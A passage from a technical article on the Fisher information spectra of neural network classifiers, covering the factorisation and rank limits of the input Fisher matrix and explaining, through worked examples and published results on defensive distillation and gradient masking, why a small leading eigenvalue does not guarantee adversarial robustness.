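| Products of two pixels, divided by \|x\| | 1/(2π(d+2)) | 0.0002 | 307,719 | 16% |
| More complicated functions | smaller | – | the rest | 2% |

The values in the first and third rows are approximate because the remaining terms can add a little to them. As before, the leading direction raises the output for every image in proportion to the image's length, and it exists because ReLU activations are never negative. Its eigenvalue here grows with the number of inputs, not hidden units, because Takeuchi and colleagues scale the hidden weights down as the hidden layer widens. Smaller eigenvalues belong to more complicated functions. Estimating a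 component accurately takes a number of examples inversely proportional to its eigenvalue, so this network in effect learns simple functions before complicated ones.

*A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point* (Couto, Mourão and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks with one output and no biases, and lets all the weights vary. A "student" network learns to copy a random "teacher" of the same architecture, and the analysis focuses on the point where their weights agree. The error is zero there, so the Hessian of the loss equals F exactly.

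A linear student with N_i inputs and N_h hidden units has (N_i + 1)N_h weights, but its Fisher information matrix has only N_i nonzero eigenvalues, one for each coefficient of the linear function it computes. Couto and colleagues derive the distribution of these eigenvalues analytically for large networks and study nonlinear networks numerically. With the activation function x + x², most eigenvalues approach zero as the network grows, while a single one diverges. With the error function, an S-shaped curve much like tanh, a bulk of eigenvalues also gathers near zero, while another group, with as many eigenvalues as there are hidden units, does not shift. In this case no eigenvalue diverges, and none is exactly zero.

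Karakida, Akaho and Amari's condition predicts this difference, though Couto and colleagues don't connect it to centring. The function x + x² has a Gaussian mean of 1, so its network is not centred and should have one growing outlier for its one output. The error function is odd, so its Gaussian mean is zero, and without biases its network should have no growing outlier.

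## How the input spectrum follows from the network's gradients

The results on F assumed random weights, very wide layers and Gaussian inputs. The spectrum of the input Fisher matrix G(x) is lopsided simply because a classifier usually has far more input pixels than classes. This follows from the chain rule for any network with a softmax output, trained or untrained.

### The factorisation

The logarithm of a softmax probability is log p_c = f_c − log Σ_k exp(f_k). Differentiating it with respect to the input gives

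∇log p_c = ∇f_c − Σ_k p_k ∇f_k,

where every gradient is with respect to x. The right-hand side is the gradient of class c's logit minus the average logit gradient, with the model's probabilities as weights. G(x) averages the outer product of this vector with itself over the classes, again with weights p_c. It is therefore the covariance matrix of the logit gradients when one draws the class from the model's own probabilities, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Let J(x) be the logit Jacobian, the C × d matrix whose rows are the logit gradients, and let Q(p) = diag(p) − ppᵀ be the softmax covariance. Then

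G(x) = J(x)ᵀ Q(p) J(x).

J(x) depends on how the network computes its logits near x, and Q(p) depends only on the probabilities at x. *The Geometry of Manifold Learning* (Novelli, Tron and colleagues, 2026) gets the same two factors by differentiating the probabilities, whose Jacobian is Q(p)J(x).

A small input perturbation v changes logit c by about ∇f_c · v, and vᵀG(x)v is the variance of these C changes under the predicted class probabilities p. So a perturbation affects the output only if it changes some logits more than others.

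Take a classifier with four pixels and three classes, probabilities p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and logit gradients (2, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). Each of the first three pixels drives one logit, and the fourth does nothing. Multiplying out the factors gives

```
         0.84  −0.28  −0.14   0
G(x) =  −0.28   0.16  −0.02   0
        −0.14  −0.02   0.09   0
         0      0      0      0
```

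The top-left entry of G(x) is the variance of the three logits' slopes along the first pixel. The slopes are 2, 0 and 0, with mean 1.4, so the variance is 0.7 × 0.6² + 0.3 × 1.4² = 0.84. The eigenvalues of G(x) are about 0.959, 0.131, 0 and 0.

The leading eigenvector is about (0.94, −0.32, −0.14, 0). Moving the input along it raises the first logit and lowers the other two. For a step of length 0.1, the quadratic approximation gives a KL divergence of ½ × 0.959 × 0.01 = 0.0048. The exact value is 0.0047 for a step forward, which raises the first class's probability from 0.70 to 0.74, and 0.0049 for a step backward, which lowers it to 0.65.

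### Directions without effect

One of the two zero eigenvalues belongs to the unused fourth pixel. The other belongs to the direction (½, 1, 1, 0), which raises all three logits by the same amount and so, as with the weights, leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Q(p) maps only equal shifts of all the logits to zero, so it has rank C − 1, and G(x) has rank at most C − 1. An input direction v has eigenvalue zero exactly when all entries of J(x)v are equal.

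For CIFAR-10, with 3072 input values and ten classes, at most nine eigenvalues of G(x) are nonzero, so at least 3063 independent input directions have no first-order effect on the probabilities. Grementieri and Fioresi (2021), in *Model-centric Data Manifold*, prove this rank limit and call these directions "noise directions". They call G(x) the local data matrix, while Novelli and colleagues and *Geometry of Singular Foliations and Learning Manifolds in ReLU Networks* (2024) call it the data information matrix.

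The directions with eigenvalue zero depend only on J(x). Softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so Q(p) always has rank C − 1, and growing confidence shrinks the nonzero eigenvalues but never makes them zero. A ReLU network splits the input space into regions in which the logits are linear and J is constant, so a step of any length along a zero-eigenvalue direction leaves the probabilities unchanged if it stays within the region. The directions change at the border to the next region. Novelli and colleagues prove that this change is abrupt for almost any choice of weights, meaning that no smoothly varying set of vectors spans the sensitive directions across the whole input space.

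Grementieri and Fioresi tested the distinction on a small convolutional network trained on MNIST. Moving an image along the noise directions covered it in noise until a person could no longer read the digit, but the network still classified it with high confidence. Moving only along the sensitive directions could turn one digit into another. The intermediate images were ambiguous, and the network assigned a low probability to every class. The name "noise directions" fits this experiment better than it fits the definition, which covers any change that does not affect the logits, including changes that matter to a person. For the same reason, Sengupta and Anastasio warn against treating the insensitive part of a medical scan as irrelevant.

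For a single image, the parameter Fisher matrix also has rank at most C − 1. But F is an average over N images, each with its own sensitive directions, so the limit rises to N(C − 1). For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the limit is 540,000, more than the 478,410 weights of van de Ven's digit classifier. The rank limit therefore allows F to have no zero eigenvalues, but requires at least 775 of the 784 eigenvalues of G(x) to be zero.

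### One gradient per class

The low rank also makes the spectrum quick to compute. Sengupta and Anastasio use the C vectors √p_c ∇log p_c as the columns of a d × C matrix B, so that G(x) = BBᵀ. The C × C matrix BᵀB has the same nonzero eigenvalues. Karakida and colleagues used the same fact to replace F with its dual. If a is a unit eigenvector of BᵀB with nonzero eigenvalue λ, then Ba/√λ is the matching eigenvector of G(x).

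In the three-class example, the average logit gradient is (1.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0). Subtracting it from each logit gradient gives (0.6, −0.2, −0.1, 0), (−1.4, 0.8, −0.1, 0) and (−1.4, −0.2, 0.9, 0). After scaling by √p_c, their dot products are

```
         0.287  −0.370  −0.235
BᵀB =   −0.370   0.522   0.242
        −0.235   0.242   0.281
```

This matrix has eigenvalues 0.959, 0.131 and 0, as it should. Its trace, 1.09, is the total sensitivity over all directions.

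Most of the computation is one backward pass per class. Forming BᵀB then takes about dC² operations, and finding its eigenvalues takes about C³. For a three-class scan of 256 × 256 pixels, one stores three gradients of 65,536 numbers each instead of the 4.3 billion entries of G(x). For ImageNet, a large photograph dataset with 1000 classes, the method needs 1000 backward passes per image. If only the leading eigenvalue matters, one can use power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by G(x) until it lines up with the leading eigenvector. Each multiplication can apply J(x), Q(p) and J(x)ᵀ in turn without forming any of these matrices, so it takes about as much computation as a few passes through the network.

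Zhang and colleagues also describe a version that tries many random vectors and keeps the largest value of vᵀG(x)v/‖v‖². They note that this works badly in input space because the chance that a random vector lines up with the leading eigenvector falls exponentially with the number of pixels. They instead draw the vectors in the C-dimensional space of BᵀB, where a few draws can come close to the leading eigenvector.

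With two classes there is nothing left to search. Let s = f₁ − f₂ be the difference of the logits. Sengupta and Anastasio show that

G(x) = p₁p₂ ∇s ∇sᵀ.

In a two-class problem, such as detecting an enlarged heart on a chest X-ray, the input Fisher matrix has only one nonzero eigenvalue, p₁p₂‖∇s‖², where s is the first class's logit minus the second's. Its eigenvector points along ∇s. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss lies along the same line for either label, since it is −p₂∇s for the first class and p₁∇s for the second. The Fisher matrix therefore gives the same direction as the loss gradient and adds only a scale, whose factor p₁p₂ is largest when the classifier is undecided. The Fisher matrix can give a direction that the loss gradient misses only when there are three or more classes.

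### Random and worst-case nudges

Suppose one draws a nudge of fixed length ε in a uniformly random direction. On average it puts a share 1/d of its squared length on each eigenvector, so the average of vᵀG(x)v is ε² tr G(x)/d. The worst nudge of the same length gives ε²λmax. The ratio between them is

d λmax / tr G(x) ≥ d/(C − 1),

because the trace is a sum of at most C − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, none larger than λmax. The table applies this to the input sizes and class counts that Grementieri and Fioresi list.

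| Dataset | Input values d | Classes C | Directions with zero first-order effect, at least | Worst-case over average random KL, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 10 | 775 | 87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10 | 3,063 | 341 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 100 | 2,973 | 31 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 1,000 | 149,529 | 150 |

The ratio is smallest when all C − 1 eigenvalues are equal. If one eigenvalue dominates, the ratio approaches d, which is 3072 for CIFAR-10. In the four-pixel example, the ratio is 4 × 0.959/1.09 = 3.5, between the minimum of 2 and the maximum of 4.

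The KL divergence grows with the square of the perturbation's length, so random noise on a CIFAR-10 image has to be at least √341 ≈ 18 times as long as a worst-case perturbation to change the output by the same amount on average. This explains how a classifier can tolerate visible random noise and still react strongly to a much smaller chosen perturbation. When a single eigenvalue dominates, about one in a thousand random perturbations produces more than eleven times the average KL divergence, while the worst case produces 3072 times the average.

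The ratio follows from the numbers of pixels and classes, so untrained networks and networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations have it too. A large ratio therefore does not indicate that a classifier is fragile. Classifiers differ in the size of λmax, which depends on both J(x) and Q(p).

### Bounds from the probabilities

Sun, in a paper for the 2026 edition of the machine-learning conference ICLR, studies Q(p) by itself. He calls the low-dimensional space of output distributions the "core space" and derives limits on the eigenvalues of its Fisher matrix, which for logits is Q(p). The eigenvalues add up to 1 − ‖p‖², where ‖p‖² is the sum of the squared probabilities. The largest eigenvalue is

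- at least the second-largest probability, at least the largest p_c(1 − p_c), and at least (1 − ‖p‖²)/(C − 1);
- at most the largest probability, at most twice the largest p_c(1 − p_c), and at most 1 − ‖p‖².

For class probabilities p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the bounds place the largest eigenvalue of diag(p) − ppᵀ between 0.23 and 0.42, and its true value is 0.334. Sun reports that the bounds usually confine this eigenvalue to a narrow range in simulations.

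These limits also constrain the input spectrum, because λmax of G(x) cannot exceed λmax of Q(p) times ‖J(x)‖², where ‖J(x)‖ is the largest factor by which J(x) stretches a vector. In the example ‖J(x)‖² is 4, so the bound is 1.34, and the true value is 0.959. Zhang and colleagues state a tighter but false bound, ‖J(x)‖² times the largest p_c(1 − p_c). In the example it gives 0.21 × 4 = 0.84, below the true eigenvalue. The factor of 2 from Sun's upper limit is necessary in their proof, and their own table of layer norms includes it for softmax. The error affects neither the eigenvalues they compute directly nor their comparison of architectures, which is based on the layer norms.

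Sun also shows that Q(p) lies between two simpler matrices. The upper one is diag(p). The lower one keeps only the leading eigenvalue μ of Q(p) and its eigenvector a, and equals μaaᵀ. He uses both to bound F, and the factorisation allows the same step for G(x):

μ (J(x)ᵀa)(J(x)ᵀa)ᵀ ≤ G(x) ≤ Σ_c p_c ∇f_c ∇f_cᵀ,

where "≤" means that the right-hand matrix gives at least as large a value of vᵀ(matrix)v for every v. In the example, the lower matrix has a largest eigenvalue of 0.941, within two percent of 0.959, while the upper one has 2.8. The lower bound is also the cheaper of the two. J(x)ᵀa is the gradient of one number, the logits weighted by a, so it takes a single backward pass even with 1000 classes. It is most accurate when the classifier is confident, since its error in approximating Q(p) shrinks as one probability approaches 1, whereas the error of diag(p) is never below 1/C.

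### The averaged input metric

The averaged input metric A of Karakida and colleagues covers nudges to the input and to all hidden activations. With these collected in one long vector h, it is

A = E[ Σ_k ∇_h f_k ∇_h f_kᵀ ],

where E averages over inputs. For a small nudge v to h, the same for every input, vᵀAv is the average squared change in the logits. The part of A that belongs to the input alone is the closest relative of G(x).

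In the wide random networks described earlier, the spectrum of A is lopsided like that of F, but on a different scale. The mean eigenvalue of A is of order 1/M and its λmax is of order one, whereas λmax of F grows in proportion to M. This is because the gradient with respect to a weight contains an activation, and summing the squares of a layer's M activations gives a factor of M. The gradient with respect to an activation contains a weight instead, and summing the squares of M weights gives only σ_w², because the weight variance is σ_w²/M.

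For the three-layer ReLU network used earlier, σ_w² = 2, and the first layer has q̃₁ = 1 and q̃₂ = 0.302. With 100 images, the largest eigenvalue of the input part of A for one output is 2 × (0.99 × 0.302 + 0.01) ≈ 0.62. Another 99 eigenvalues equal 0.014, and the rest are zero.

Karakida and colleagues compared the theory with tanh networks of width 500, with ten outputs and 1000 Gaussian inputs. Over 100 random seeds, the ten largest eigenvalues were separated from the others, both for the whole of A and for its input part. Adding a softmax spread these ten over a wide range, as it does for F.

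The eigenvector of λmax for output k is the average gradient E[∇_h f_k]. A perturbation along its input part raises the score of class k on all images. The leading eigenvector of G(x) is specific to one image and may differ for another. If the logit gradients of different images disagree, they partly cancel in the average, so A can have small eigenvalues while every G(x) has large ones. The ReLU network shows some of this effect, as the largest eigenvalue is 2 for a single image and 0.62 after averaging over 100 images. A is also sensitive to perturbations that raise every logit equally, while G(x) is not.

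Karakida and colleagues speculate that the leading eigenvector of A may be related to adversarial attacks, but add that this conclusion "will require careful considerations". Their caution is justified, because A describes a single perturbation shared by all inputs of a random network, whereas an attacker chooses a separate perturbation for each image and targets a trained network.

The same calculation can describe G(x) in a wide random network. The gradients of different logits are nearly perpendicular and equally long, so J(x)J(x)ᵀ is close to σ_w²q̃₁ times the identity matrix. The nonzero eigenvalues of G(x) are therefore about σ_w²q̃₁ times those of Q(p). For the ReLU network with p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), they are about 0.67 and 0.25 at any large width, whereas λmax of F grows with width.

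### From weights to inputs

Although F and G(x) scale differently, the first layer connects them. If W₁ is the first layer's weight matrix and δ is the backward signal of a logit f at that layer, then

∂f/∂W₁ = δxᵀ and ∂f/∂x = W₁ᵀδ.

Ollivier uses the first identity to write the Fisher block for a single unit's incoming weights exactly. Each entry is the average over the data of the product of two incoming activities and a measure of how strongly the output responds to that unit.

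A change in the first-layer weights W₁ can have the same effect on the network's output as a change in the input. Adding a small vector v to the input x shifts the first layer's pre-activations by W₁v. Adding W₁vxᵀ/‖x‖² to W₁ instead shifts them by the same amount for this x, so the output changes identically. This weight change has length ‖W₁v‖/‖x‖, which is at most ‖W₁‖/‖x‖ times the length of v, where ‖W₁‖ is the largest factor by which W₁ stretches a vector. A network that is insensitive to small changes in W₁ must therefore be insensitive to small changes in x, unless ‖W₁‖ is large or ‖x‖ is small.

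Stated for eigenvalues, with F₁(x) as the first-layer block of F computed from the single input x,

λ_i(G(x)) ≤ (‖W₁‖²/‖x‖²) λ_i(F₁(x)) for every i.

To see this, stack the backward signals of the C logits as the rows of a matrix D and let S = DᵀQ(p)D. Then G(x) = W₁ᵀSW₁. The nonzero eigenvalues of F₁(x) are ‖x‖² times those of S, and going from S to W₁ᵀSW₁ multiplies each eigenvalue by at most ‖W₁‖². The inequality holds at any level of confidence because the softmax covariance Q(p) is part of S and so appears on both sides of the inequality.

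In the wide random ReLU network, the inequality is loose by a factor of about 4. The eigenvalues of J(x)J(x)ᵀ are close to 2, but the inequality allows values up to about 8, because a square Gaussian matrix W₁ with σ_w² = 2 has ‖W₁‖² close to 8. There is no matching inequality in the other direction, because the input gradient W₁ᵀδ can be small or even zero when δ is large.

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, published the version for a network with one output. They use it to explain why flat minima, where the training loss curves little in weight space, may be good for robustness. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, extend it to several outputs. Both papers use squared error and assume the network fits its training data, so the Hessian of the loss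 equals F. Their result is that the squared length of the input gradients, averaged over the images, is at most ‖W₁‖² times the trace of the Hessian, divided by the smallest ‖x‖² in the training set.

### Why the leading eigenvalue of F gives no such limit

λmax of F is a more familiar measure of sharpness than the trace, but it can't replace the trace here. The weight change W₁vxᵀ/‖x‖² has the same effect as adding v to the input only at the image x. At other images its effect is different and may be close to zero, and F averages over all the images. If 100 images have perpendicular weight gradients with squared length 1000, each image alone gives an eigenvalue of 1000, but F has 100 eigenvalues of 10.

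The mean subtraction described earlier, for example, cut λmax of F from 1010 to 10 for 100 images without changing J(x) for any image. Once training is over, the subtracted average is a constant, so it does not affect the derivative of the logits with respect to the input.

The trace does not have this problem, because the trace of an average is the average of the traces. Multiplying λmax by the number of nonzero eigenvalues gives an upper bound on the trace, but for 50,000 CIFAR-10 images that number can be 450,000, which makes the bound useless.

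Ma and Ying connect the trace to training. Near a minimum that fits the data, stochastic gradient descent with learning rate η is stable only if the mean squared gradient of each weight is at most 2/η. A larger learning rate therefore lowers this limit and, through W₁, the limit on the input gradients. The resulting bound on the trace is weak because it sums 2/η over all the weights. For a one-output network with 478,410 weights and η = 0.1, it is about 9.6 million.

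### Rescaled layers

Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can change F without changing the function. If the first layer's weights and biases are multiplied by 10 and the second layer's weights are divided by 10, every output and G(x) stay the same, because ReLU(10u) = 10 ReLU(u). The first-layer backward signals shrink tenfold, which reduces the eigenvalues of F₁(x) by a factor of 100, while ‖W₁‖² grows by a factor of 100. The right-hand side of the inequality is therefore unchanged.

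The rest of F does change. The second layer now receives activations ten times as large, so the eigenvalues of its block grow by a factor of 100. Increasing the scaling factor makes λmax and the trace of F grow without bound but changes no prediction. Comparing two networks by the sharpness of their loss can therefore mislead even if both compute the same function.

Ma and Ying answer that training doesn't produce such lopsided networks. Under gradient descent with small steps, W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ stays nearly constant for the first two layers' weight matrices, and the same holds for later neighbouring pairs, so one layer cannot grow alone. They also measured ‖W₁‖ in a fully connected network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. It rose from 1.03 at the start to 2.01 after 10,000 steps, had almost stopped growing by 20,000, and reached 2.27 after 50,000. This growth is mild,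 but the inequality contains ‖W₁‖², so the same value of F₁(x) allows nearly five times as much input sensitivity at the end of training as at the start.

Ma and Ying found that weight gradients and input gradients were strongly correlated across networks trained with different learning rates and batch sizes, both for the Fashion-MNIST network and for VGG-11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues trained 100 networks for each of several combinations of dataset and architecture and measured the average of ‖J(x)‖, which is the square root of λmax of G(x) with the factor Q(p) left out. This average correlated positively with the sharpness, but in some settings it correlated negatively with the full bound, because the prefactor ‖W₁‖/‖x‖ varied so much between networks. When they summed the sensitivities to the inputs of all layers and included every layer's weights in the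 bound, the correlation was positive in every setting.

Chen and colleagues found no correlation between raw sharpness and raw input sensitivity in 181 pretrained vision transformers. After they normalised the sharpness by the size of the weights and the sensitivity by the size of the input, flatter networks tended to be less sensitive, although some families of models, such as MobileViT, did not fit the trend. The models had been trained with cross-entropy, which is nearly flat for a confident network whatever its input gradients are. Chen and colleagues therefore passed the logits through a sigmoid and computed the sharpness for a squared error. Their correlations thus concern J(x) and do not show whether the eigenvalues of G(x), which also depend on the network's confidence, follow the sharpness of the training loss.

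## Why a small leading eigenvalue does not guarantee robustness

The leading eigenvalue of G(x) is a rate of change at x, so it gives the margin, the distance to the class boundary, only if one also knows how much change is needed to reach the boundary and whether the rate stays constant. Zhang and colleagues infer robustness from the local rate when they write that a confident prediction, which shrinks G(x), indicates "a stable and robust region".

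### Multiplying the logits

Suppose a two-class classifier's logit difference s = f₁ − f₂ is linear in the input, with a gradient of length 2. At an input x where s = 2, the first class has probability 0.88, and the two-class formula λmax = p₁p₂‖∇s‖² gives 0.105 × 4 = 0.42. The predicted class changes where s reaches zero, and s falls by at most 2 per unit of distance, so the margin is 2/2 = 1.

Multiplying both logits by 5 doesn't change the sign of s at any input, so every predicted label and every margin stays the same. At x, s is now 10 and its gradient has length 10, which again gives a margin of 1. But the probability of the first class rises to 0.99995. The squared gradient length is 25 times larger, while p₁p₂ is about 2,300 times smaller. As a result, λmax drops by a factor of about 90, to 0.0045, even though the classifier is exactly as easy to fool.

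The table also covers a division by 5. The last two columns compare the quadratic approximation, ½λmax, with the exact KL divergence for a step of length 1 to the boundary.

| Logits multiplied by | Probability of the first class | λmax | Margin | Approximate KL | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.038 | 1 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.0045 | 1 | 0.0023 | 0.69 |

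The approximation is good for the hesitant classifier, a third too low for the original one, and too low by a factor of 300 for the confident one. It fails for the confident classifier because the output probabilities are saturated at x but not at the boundary, where p₁p₂ is 0.25 and λmax is 25, over 5,000 times its value at x.

Real networks behave similarly. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) measured the gradient of a cross-entropy loss at ordinary images and at the closest adversarial examples. The gradient averaged 2⁻²⁰ at the ordinary images and 2⁻¹ at the adversarial examples, about half a million times larger.

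Zhang and colleagues tested the quadratic approximation on 500 CIFAR-10 images, using four adversarially trained networks and changes of at most 8/255 per pixel. The error was at most 0.0017, and they concluded that it was negligible. However, they divided the error by λmax instead of the approximate divergence, ½δᵀG(x)δ, so their ratio is not a relative error.

A large leading eigenvalue limits the margin more tightly than a small one. In the linear two-class model, λmax times the squared margin equals s²p₁p₂, which never exceeds 0.44, so the margin is at most 0.66/√λmax. An eigenvalue of 100 means the boundary is no more than 0.066 away, but an eigenvalue of 0.0045 allows any margin up to about 10.

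### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, a well-known defence against adversarial perturbations, unintentionally multiplied the logits. It trains a network with the logits divided by a temperature T, such as 100, before the softmax. A second network of the same size then trains at the same temperature, using the first network's probabilities as labels. When the second network classifies new images, T is set back to 1.

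*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) reported that distillation reduced the gradients with respect to the input by factors above 10³⁰. The mean gradient amplitude exceeded 0.001 for 4,763 of 10,000 images without distillation, and for only 172 with distillation at temperature T = 100. The paper interpreted the small gradients as a sign that the network had become smoother around the data.

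*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) found that a network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns logits about 100 times larger. The sum of their absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary MNIST network and 482 in the distilled one. At temperature 1, these logits saturate the softmax so completely that many gradients round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. λmax of G(x) would also round to zero if computed this way.

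Carlini and Wagner modified an existing attack that changes a few pixels to turn a digit into a chosen other digit. The original attack succeeded on 0.45% of images against the distilled network. They divided the logits by the distillation temperature T, as in training, and made two smaller changes. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images, changing 36 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels against an ordinary network. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, they varied T from 1 to 100 on MNIST and found essentially no correlation (−0.05) between T and the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

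The effect still appears in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, by Xuan, Yang and Li (2025). They trained a ResNet50 network on CIFAR-10 at various temperatures, tested it at temperature 1, and attacked it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps along the gradient of the loss and pulls the result back within the allowed distance of the image. Accuracy under PGD was 0% for the network trained at temperature 1 and 94% for the one trained at temperature 100. Under Carlini and Wagner's C&W attack, accuracy rose only from 19% to 37%, and they acknowledge that the networks do not resist attacks aimed at a chosen class.

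Xuan and colleagues argue that testing at temperature 1 leaves the attacker's gradients at full strength. This is doubtful, because a network trained at temperature 100 should saturate at temperature 1. Much of the gain under PGD probably comes from distillation again, although they also find that the images are about equally far from all the wrong classes, which leaves PGD without a clear direction.

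### Direction and length

Even without saturation, the leading eigenvector need not point to the nearest boundary, partly because its sign is arbitrary. In the original linear model, a unit step towards the boundary gives a KL divergence of 0.33. A unit step the other way gives 0.13 and raises the first class's probability from 0.88 to 0.98. The loss check that Zhao and colleagues use fixes the sign problem.

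With three or more classes, the leading eigenvector can also point towards a class other than the one with the nearest boundary. Suppose the probabilities are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the first logit is constant, the second rises by 1 per unit along one pixel, and the third rises by 2 per unit along another. The nearest boundary is with the second class, log(0.6/0.3)/1 = 0.69 away. The leading eigenvector is about (−0.33, 0.94) and points mostly towards the third class, whose boundary it reaches after 0.95. It is the direction in which the whole distribution changes most, which need not be the shortest way to a new label. Checking the logit difference for each rival class separately avoids the problem.

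The choice of distance also matters. The leading eigenvector is the worst small perturbation of a fixed Euclidean length, but many attacks instead limit the change to each pixel, often to 8/255 of the brightness range. Two linear classifiers with 784 input pixels, s = 2 and a gradient of length 2 both have λmax = 0.42 and a Euclidean margin of 1. If the whole gradient is on one pixel, that pixel has to change by 1, the full brightness range, to reach the boundary. If the gradient is spread evenly, its magnitude is 2/28 at each pixel, and changing all 784 pixels by 0.036 is enough.

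A per-pixel limit on the perturbation requires maximising vᵀG(x)v over a cube instead of a sphere. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, give a method for the corresponding problem with the logit Jacobian J(x). Like power iteration, it alternates a forward pass through J(x) with a backward pass through J(x)ᵀ, but it keeps only the sign of each pixel's value after each backward pass. Multiplying by Q(p) between the two passes adapts the method to G(x).

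### Curvature

So far the logits have been linear. If they are nonlinear, the gradient at x can give the wrong distance to the boundary even without softmax. Suppose s starts at 2 and falls with slope 0.1 for the first 0.05 units of distance, then with slope 20 once the input enters another linear region of a ReLU network. Extrapolating from x puts the boundary 20 units away, but it is about 0.15 units away.

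How common this is depends on the network. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* followed the straight line from each of the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10 to an adversarial example. The target class's logit was nearly linear along these lines, with a correlation above 0.9, and most of the nonlinearity in these ordinary networks came from the softmax. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) notes that adversarial training with single-step attacks can instead produce a network whose loss is poorly approximated by a linear function.

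An attacker can correct for curvature by recomputing the attack direction along the way. *Canonical foliations of neural networks* (2022) does this with a two-step attack that bends its path according to the curvature of the Fisher metric, and reports that it was more effective at every perturbation size tested. PGD also recomputes its direction at every step.

### Masked gradients

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples, even though such examples exist. Saturation is one form of it. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a cleaner example, in which an added layer rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels per unit of brightness. The network classifies almost as before, but the rounding function is flat between its jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. J(x) and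 every eigenvalue of G(x) are then zero as well, while the margin hardly changes.

CLEVER, the target of Goodfellow's criticism, estimates a network's margin from the largest gradient among many random points near x. In reply, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) points out that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids saturation at the output, and that sampling many points is likely to escape a small flat region around x. Both techniques would improve an estimate based on G(x). But the paper concedes that non-differentiable layers remain a problem, and sampling does not help when the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Using logits also does not stop sigmoid units inside the network from saturating, which Goodfellow notes can make their gradients round to zero.

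A more reliable check avoids the network's own gradients. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* built adversarial examples that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence, then tested them on a distilled network. At the highest confidence setting, nearly all of them fooled the distilled network. Another option is to query the network with many trial perturbations. Croce and Hein (2020) include an attack of this kind in AutoAttack, the set of four standard attacks they present in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They ran AutoAttack on over 50 published models and found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one.

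### What the repairs fix

The best case for λmax starts near the boundary. There Q(p) is spread out, and with two classes p₁p₂ stays between 0.10 and 0.25 as long as neither probability exceeds 0.88. λmax then gives the gradient length to within a factor of about 1.5. Confident images can be handled too, because the probabilities are known and their effect can be divided out:

‖∇s‖ = √(λmax / p₁p₂) and s = log(p₁/p₂).

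The linear estimate of the margin, |s|/‖∇s‖, can be computed from G(x) and the probabilities together, unless the numbers have rounded to zero, but not from λmax alone.

Two simpler repairs are to use the gradient of the logits without Q(p), or to fix the temperature before comparing models. For example, one can choose each model's temperature so that its confidence matches its accuracy on held-out images. The table applies the repairs to the original input, to the same input after multiplying the logits by 5, and to another input where the unscaled network has s = 8 and a gradient of length 10. (The network must be nonlinear for its gradient to differ between inputs.)

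| Measure | Original input | Same input, logits × 5 | Another input |
|---|---|---|---|
| λmax | 0.42 | 0.0045 | 0.034 |
| λmax at a common temperature | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.034 |
| ‖∇s‖² | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| \|s\|/‖∇s‖ | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Margin, if s is linear up to the boundary | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

Using a common temperature removes the difference between a network and its rescaled copy, but confidence still affects comparisons between images. The leading eigenvalue is 12 times smaller for the third input than for the first, although the third is closer to the boundary. The ranking also depends on the temperature. Dividing all logits by 4 changes the eigenvalues to 0.059 for the first input and 0.66 for the third, which reverses the order.

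The right correction also depends on the network. Distilled networks need their logits divided, whereas *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) multiplies the logits by 10 when attacking networks trained with some images weighted more than others.

The gradient of s does not saturate, but it grows with the logits, so by this measure the rescaled copy is 25 times more sensitive. The eigenvalues of J(x)ᵀJ(x) have the same defect.

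Only |s|/‖∇s‖ is correct in all three columns, because the scale cancels. With more classes, one takes the smallest value of (f_c − f_j)/‖∇f_c − ∇f_j‖ over every class j other than the predicted class c. This takes the same C backward passes as computing the full spectrum of G(x). For a per-pixel limit, one replaces the length of the gradient with the sum of its absolute entries.

Attack designers have arrived at similar ratios. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) uses gradients of logit differences and proves that rescaling or shifting the logits does not change the attack's result. Croce and Hein divide the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. To show why the scale of the logits matters, they ran PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss on a published CIFAR-10 defence.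 Almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack failed, but dividing the logits by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

Curvature and masking are still problems because the ratio relies on the gradient at x. In the example with two slopes, the ratio estimates a margin of 20 when the true margin is 0.15, and for a network behind a rounding layer the estimate is infinite. Recomputing the gradient along the path helps with curvature, and gradient-free attacks help with masking. As Goodfellow points out, however, a successful attack gives only an upper bound on the margin, and a security guarantee needs a lower bound.

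## Measured weight spectra of trained networks

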